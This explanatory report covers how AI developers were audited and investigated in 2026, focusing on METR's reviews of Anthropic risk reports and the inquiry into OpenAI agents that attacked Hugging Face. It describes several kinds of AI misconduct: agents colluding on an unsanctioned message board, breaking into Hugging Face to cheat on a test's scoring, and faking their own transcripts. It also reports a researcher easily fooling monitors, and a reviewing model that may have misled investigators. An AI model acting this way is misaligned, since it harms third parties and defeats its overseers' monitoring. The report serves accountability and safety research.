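In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for models with this rating, to protect against misaligned behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

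OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

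The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't excuse failing to follow the framework on those grounds. OpenAI followed the framework only if its reading of the text is right and the model lacks long-range autonomy.

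Outsiders could judge the wording, but it was harder for them to judge the model's autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure. To assess the company's conclusion, they would want the detailed test results and the experts' reasoning, and SB 53 gave the Midas Project no right to either.

The complaint had not led to a public ruling when Nolan reported on it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and OpenAI maintained that it had complied. An auditor might have prevented the dispute by checking the framework for ambiguities months earlier.

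### Subpoenas and lawsuits

State and federal authorities can also seek records under older and broader laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further by opening an investigation in September 2026 and serving OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued the company on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The state still has to prove these allegations.

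Developers can negotiate even over a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and pointed out that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

The lawsuit should give California a stronger way to get the records. In discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, the state can request internal documents, send written questions and question employees under oath. If OpenAI objects that a request is too broad or would expose trade secrets, a judge can rule on the objection and restrict who sees the material. Discovery could produce the logs and transcripts that the state AI laws don't require. But it can take years, much of the evidence may stay sealed,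 and a settlement could end it early.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed its inquiry into AI developers on 30 September without saying whether it had found any violations, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers past safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to make executives testify under oath. The FTC can sue over deceptive practices, so it has reason to compare a developer's public safety claims with its internal test results.

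Both cases affect what a developer gains by refusing access, though neither gives an external auditor a right to it. A developer that expects to give its incident records to the government has less reason to withhold them from an auditor bound by confidentiality. A credible independent review may also help the developer's defence.

The government can subpoena an auditor's notes and drafts. The developer's lawyers may therefore want the auditor to see less, write less down, or work under their direction in the hope that legal privilege will protect the results. An auditor would benefit from a contract that specifies who keeps its notes and what happens if a subpoena arrives.

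### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

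Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, write that it would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to evaluate whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An Illinois auditor only has to check compliance, so an auditor under the federal bill would have a better argument for testing the models and examining their internals. How much access the auditor got would still depend on the wording of the final law.

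The bill would also move frontier safety regulation in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it passed in that form before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

In mid-September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the various AI bills could be combined in time for a December vote. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form action on AI would take. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

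## METR's risk reviews and the bargaining over redactions

Anthropic began letting METR review its risk reports in 2025, well before any American law required an outside audit. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some of the evidence is confidential, so METR sees more than the public does, and the two organizations have to agree on how much of it METR may repeat.

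Anthropic released the first report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later contain (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Version 3 of the policy provides for a risk report every three to six months. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outside parties. He considers the policy a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. Anthropic changed its terms on redaction and on the review of risk reports between February and August 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). METR's access has therefore depended largely on what it and Anthropic agreed each time.

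| Review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public evidence METR had | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, with doubts about the evidence |
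| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Extra internal material, some of it from earlier work | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | The internal version of the report only | Best guess was to agree |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated AI research | Private report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

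### What METR could ask in the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as planting flaws in safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Besides the unredacted report, Anthropic shared a critical review by one of its own teams, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a company threshold for autonomy.

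METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR needed to make but mostly couldn't verify. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for reasoning about deception. When a developer formally confirms something the auditor cannot check, it gives an attestation. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence for a long list of assumptions.

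METR learned more from its follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The questions improved the public text even though METR couldn't publish the checklist answers.

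Anthropic checked METR's review before publication under a confidentiality agreement and made no changes. They had an informal understanding that this check was for leaks and gave Anthropic no say over METR's conclusions about risk.

### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the pilot report. METR used four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
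2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the developer's public reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether the missing material bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

One redacted passage concerned the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. This measure combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods. A hypothetical developer that used three times as much computation, with methods twice as efficient, would increase its effective compute sixfold. Anthropic used its estimate of the increase to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which supported its claim that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage.

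The redactions were relatively small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. Anthropic said the redacted material was commercially sensitive, and METR agreed. In the invented example, a rival that knew about the sixfold increase and could guess from Anthropic's data centres that computation had tripled could work out that the company's methods had become twice as efficient.

On balance, METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure but should summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate. METR said this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redacted content that mattered to its assessment.

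Taken literally, the fourth criterion would not have covered the estimate, because it concerns only METR's disagreements and the estimate helped METR agree. METR still disclosed that the estimate was important, which was the right decision because readers also need to know when an auditor's confidence rests on something they can't see. Here, readers had to rely on METR, which relied on Anthropic because it couldn't directly verify the estimate.

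### Evidence that was never in the report

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Its quibbles were that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

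The criteria covered only the marked gaps in the report. Anthropic also sent METR a good deal of information privately, and METR did not assess whether each item belonged in the public version. Some of it changed METR's mind. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic needed to investigate why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the review doesn't include the explanation.

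Anthropic also told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found a weakness in this part of the report using a public document. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

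Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a power METR said it wanted to remove from future agreements. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR only reworded one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

METR published two reviews, one of Anthropic's February draft and one of the version Anthropic revised in response to the first. On its website, METR recommended reading the first. In the second, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outsider pointed them out.

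Anthropic did not seek comments on any redactions in the section METR reviewed in May. But the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. If auditors judge only the marked redactions, a developer can avoid criticism by summarising its evidence vaguely and redacting nothing.

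METR found other problems in this report besides the weak staff survey. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. An auditor would have no such public evidence about a model that a developer uses only internally.

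### What the public version left out in October 2026

In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do so before Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

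Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. After reading METR's review, they would know to be more sceptical, but without the examples they couldn't tell how much more.

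The withheld examples did not overturn the conclusion that the risk was low, because that conclusion rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. As models become more capable, the case for low risk will depend more on monitoring, and examples like these will matter more. METR's statement that Anthropic redacted nothing applies only to METR's own review. Anthropic had removed important evidence from the report that METR was reviewing.

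### The redactions of November 2026

By October, METR was finishing a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

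METR published two documents on 5 November. The main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

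Each document opens with a redaction summary, a short statement which METR negotiated the right to publish. In it, METR discloses whether the developer removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. In the summary for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It had trouble describing some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

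Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. It has since become known that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

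The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it made an uncertain figure close to two sound safely below two. The uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. For example, METR used benchmark scores to estimate the acceleration and got a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

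In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that published evidence lets developers learn from each other's safety work, lets outside scientists form their own opinions, and helps people tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepted that some redactions to protect intellectual property were unavoidable.

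McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details that a rival could copy, but weaker for evidence about the size of the speed-up, unless that evidence also reveals the methods behind it. The hardest case is probably METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow further progress. Anthropic redacted this analysis, which thezvi regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR could tell the public that it had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but that it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Readers would particularly want the evidence for such an important and uncertain finding, but a competitor would also like to know which obstacles Anthropic has overcome and how.

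Anthropic and METR could have agreed to let a second evaluator or a government institute read the unredacted version and publish its own opinion. This would have been especially useful because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. A second reader could have told the public whether METR's interpretation was reasonable without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals, though Anthropic would have had to trust one more organisation with confidential information.

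### Four developers in one report

METR had already tried reviewing several developers together, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report*. In the pilot, METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

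All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

Information about architecture was especially useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring the written reasoning had a good chance of working. METR didn't need the models' weights to reach this conclusion, but it also relied on attestations that the companies hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

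METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but had no right to approve the text. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. For example, Anthropic could veto METR's March review of Anthropic's own report but not the joint report, even though the two projects overlapped.

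These terms resemble the "listed redactions" in the earlier worked example, because METR decided its own conclusions while the companies could keep their secrets out of the report. But the developer in that example could remove only the kinds of material agreed in advance, whereas each company here could withhold or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note.

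METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

### Whether common terms helped

METR got access to unreleased models and their reasoning from four companies at once, including Google and Meta, which have seldom taken part in publicly known negotiations of this kind. Common terms probably made it easier to get the companies to join. A developer that opens its internal models on its own risks looking worse than rivals that reveal nothing. In a joint report, all four took that risk together, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them.

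In return, METR mainly limited what the public would learn. It let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these choices.

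These concessions suggest that METR set its disclosure requirements low enough for a reluctant company to accept. There is less evidence that it did the same with access, since every company shared its raw chain of thought. Anthropic went further than the common terms in a separate project, letting a METR researcher work inside the company to test its monitoring of AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. METR included the results in the joint report. Nobody has published what each company originally demanded, so it isn't possible to tell which company was the most reluctant or how much that company changed the deal.

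METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", though it stood by its conclusions. The process depended on the companies' good faith. A company could have shared its most reassuring evidence, waited for METR's private report, and left without explanation if the report was unfavorable.

Silent exits can also make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join a review, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four leave. The published report then covers eight companies, two with serious problems, so the rate appears to be 25% instead of 40%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know anyone left.

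METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It could reduce this problem by naming the participants at the start, so that the public would notice if one dropped out. Some companies might then refuse to join, but Anthropic had already accepted a similar term in March, when it let METR talk publicly about a review still in progress.

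## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the terms of its investigation

METR's joint report of May 2026 covered what AI agents might do without permission inside the companies developing them. Two months later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. METR wanted records of the incident while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so they had to agree on terms within days.

The incident began during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16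 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What METR proposed and what it got

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents like this one, or at least review them in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The researchers would find out which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

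METR and Redwood Research agreed on terms with OpenAI the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

| | METR's July proposal | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Data that OpenAI collected, with more on request |
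| Training | Search the training data for similar incidents | Origins of the behaviour out of scope |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days, later six |

The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

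The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that question, because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test, but it was still worth asking. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer doesn't clear OpenAI, though, because the company chose to run the test, and did so with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

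METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. METR could perhaps have found the money for this use elsewhere, but only OpenAI could raise the limit.

OpenAI also gained from the arrangement. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also got a report it could cite when people asked for evidence.

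### Dates and topics ruled out

OpenAI set the period for investigation at 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the software that later hosted the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators couldn't check the June date because it was out of scope. The July date is well supported, since Hugging Face also says it cut the agents off that day and the transcripts are consistent with this.

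OpenAI's own timeline covers 69 days, from 12 May, when an agent left the first message for other agents, to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. The agreed period covers 18 of those days, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last seven days.

The agreement did not let the investigators study how agents took over part of OpenAI's own network after 13 July. It also excluded the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's planned fixes. It left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

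OpenAI reported that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believed this behaviour came from training agents to work in teams. OpenAI's account is plausible, but METR and Redwood had no chance to test it because they didn't see its report before publication and confirming its claims was out of scope.

The bargaining was most positional over the investigation's dates and topics. The dates make sense for an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't justify limiting outsiders to that attack. In interest-based talks, METR could have asked what OpenAI feared from a wider investigation. If the company was worried about exposing security holes it hadn't yet fixed, the two sides could have agreed to study the later events a month or two afterwards.

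METR may not have known how much the investigation's dates excluded. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the investigation began a week before OpenAI spoke about the incident at the Black Hat security conference. In that talk, OpenAI described the message boards that agents had used since May and the later compromise of its own systems. A party that agrees to a scope before the other side discloses the main facts could ask for the right to renegotiate it.

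The ban on using the main model looks less like a bargaining position, since a developer has good reason to restrict access to a model that has just attacked another company. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July, the day before the agreement, that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. It told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

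The ban meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but couldn't test what they would do under different conditions. For example, they couldn't rerun the same tasks after giving the model an easy way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI ran some experiments of its own after the incident and found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Outsiders had no way to check that result under the agreement. Supervised tests in a sealed environment might have satisfied both sides, though they would have taken OpenAI's staff away from an urgent security problem.

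### How two days became six

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Together, these entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split each file across many entries.

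| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | They had a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

After reading the first draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back. On 3 August they sent the company a detailed request for broader data, but said it was optional. They were willing to continue with the data they had if they could clearly describe what might be missing. OpenAI said that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and chose to continue with the existing data.

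The 3 August offer was interest-based. METR wanted an accurate report and OpenAI wanted to finish soon, so a report that clearly stated its gap gave each side some of what it wanted. The offer also put some pressure on OpenAI, because readers would learn how much the investigators hadn't seen.

The investigators warned in their 7 August draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back a third time. They sent a new request on 13 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day. OpenAI's willingness to find more data was probably the best feature of the arrangement, since the original terms did not require it.

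The extra days changed what the public learned. The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had successfully faked some entries in their own transcripts. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days originally planned, it could still have announced that independent researchers had examined the incident.

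### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity was missing from the data, so they checked the transcripts against the message board. If the transcripts were complete, the author of every message on the board should appear in them.

On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found authors for only three of those. This suggested that the transcripts covered about a fifth of the attack. With only 15 messages, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 7% to 45%, but entirely below half.

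OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. From 2,000 random messages, it picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for authors its search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

The sample was what Fisher and Ury would call an objective criterion. It gave OpenAI and METR a number that either side could recalculate, so they didn't have to argue about whether 285 transcripts were enough. OpenAI's own result supported METR's complaint.

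OpenAI also changed how it selected transcripts. It had assembled the first set by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, it used a simple search for ExploitGym agents that had interacted with the main board during the attack. It supplied 1,196 transcripts this way, some of which the investigators already had. The new method was an improvement because an outsider can work out what a simple search will miss.

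The investigators then drew another 100 messages. This time the search traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. It identified a likely author for six more but couldn't find the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. One message had no identifiable author.

METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that its data included a bit over 90% of that activity. In its sample of 100, one author was missing and 93 actions were found, which leaves some room for error. The 95% confidence interval starts at about 95% for the share of authors covered and runs from about 86% to 97% for the share of actions.

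This method couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, and it depended on the board being intact. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them delete messages. The investigators saw no successful deletions in the transcripts but couldn't rule them out.

METR's 90% estimate also covers only one message board over one week, not the whole incident. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to those researchers, OpenAI knew about the site by June. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's estimate, but it suggests that there was much more to investigate.

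### What the investigators took on trust

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to compare them with. Even unredacted transcripts could be wrong, because agents had faked entries in about 7% of them. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

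The investigators also relied on OpenAI to explain how it had gathered the data, and for much of what they knew about the main model, including that it was never intended for release. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the software hosting it. They thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but didn't check it carefully.

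OpenAI said it couldn't supply the time of every action in the transcripts, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to look at 18.8 million entries that they hadn't received, and saw no sign that these were intentional messages.

Because their time was limited and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. For example, it failed to make clear that one agent's misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

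No small team could have read all this material by hand in six days, or probably in six weeks. But with more time, the investigators could have checked more of the AI's analysis. It ran to over a thousand pages, and they said it probably contained errors they hadn't caught.

### What OpenAI could remove

METR and Redwood had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators had discovered was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of the findings without breaking the agreement.

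On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood would publish their terms, scope and findings. That public promise made it harder for the company to redact the report heavily. A report with many gaps would have embarrassed OpenAI, especially as the investigators could open it with a summary of the redactions.

The negotiation over the agents' raw chains of thought involved bargaining over both positions and interests. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, took the position that the public version could quote only 30. The investigators then paraphrased some of the other passages, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. This served both sides' interests, because readers could learn what the agents had been thinking while OpenAI protected most of the original wording. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained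 and used the main model.

The terms were better for the auditor than some OpenAI had set before. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the company's safety tests on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. For an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. It commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes were presumably improvements, since OpenAI's staff understood the systems better than the investigators did, but readers can't tell which ones were concessions.

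### Precedent or hand-picked access

METR and Redwood called the investigation an "excellent precedent". They praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders early, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions during an unusually busy period. An OpenAI spokesperson also called the investigation an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

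On 10 August, members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release the incident logs publicly by 24 August, according to a letter from Casar's office (2026). OpenAI replied a week late and referred them to several published accounts, including METR and Redwood's report. Casar (2026) answered that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not public release. He also objected to the dates and to the investigators' incomplete access to the models' output.

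Casar's complaint is serious for auditors because OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood in, set the scope, and then cited their report when asked for the underlying records. An auditor can't stop a developer from doing this, but it can state the limits of its work prominently enough for others to object, as Casar did.

Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information they requested. The investigators' published timeline gives a partial answer. On 3 August, OpenAI chose not to provide the broader dataset, which METR had called optional, but it supplied a narrower, nearly complete set of transcripts less than two weeks later. Blumenthal also complained that OpenAI had provided data from only a single week. The agreed period was longer, but the data did cover only about a week.

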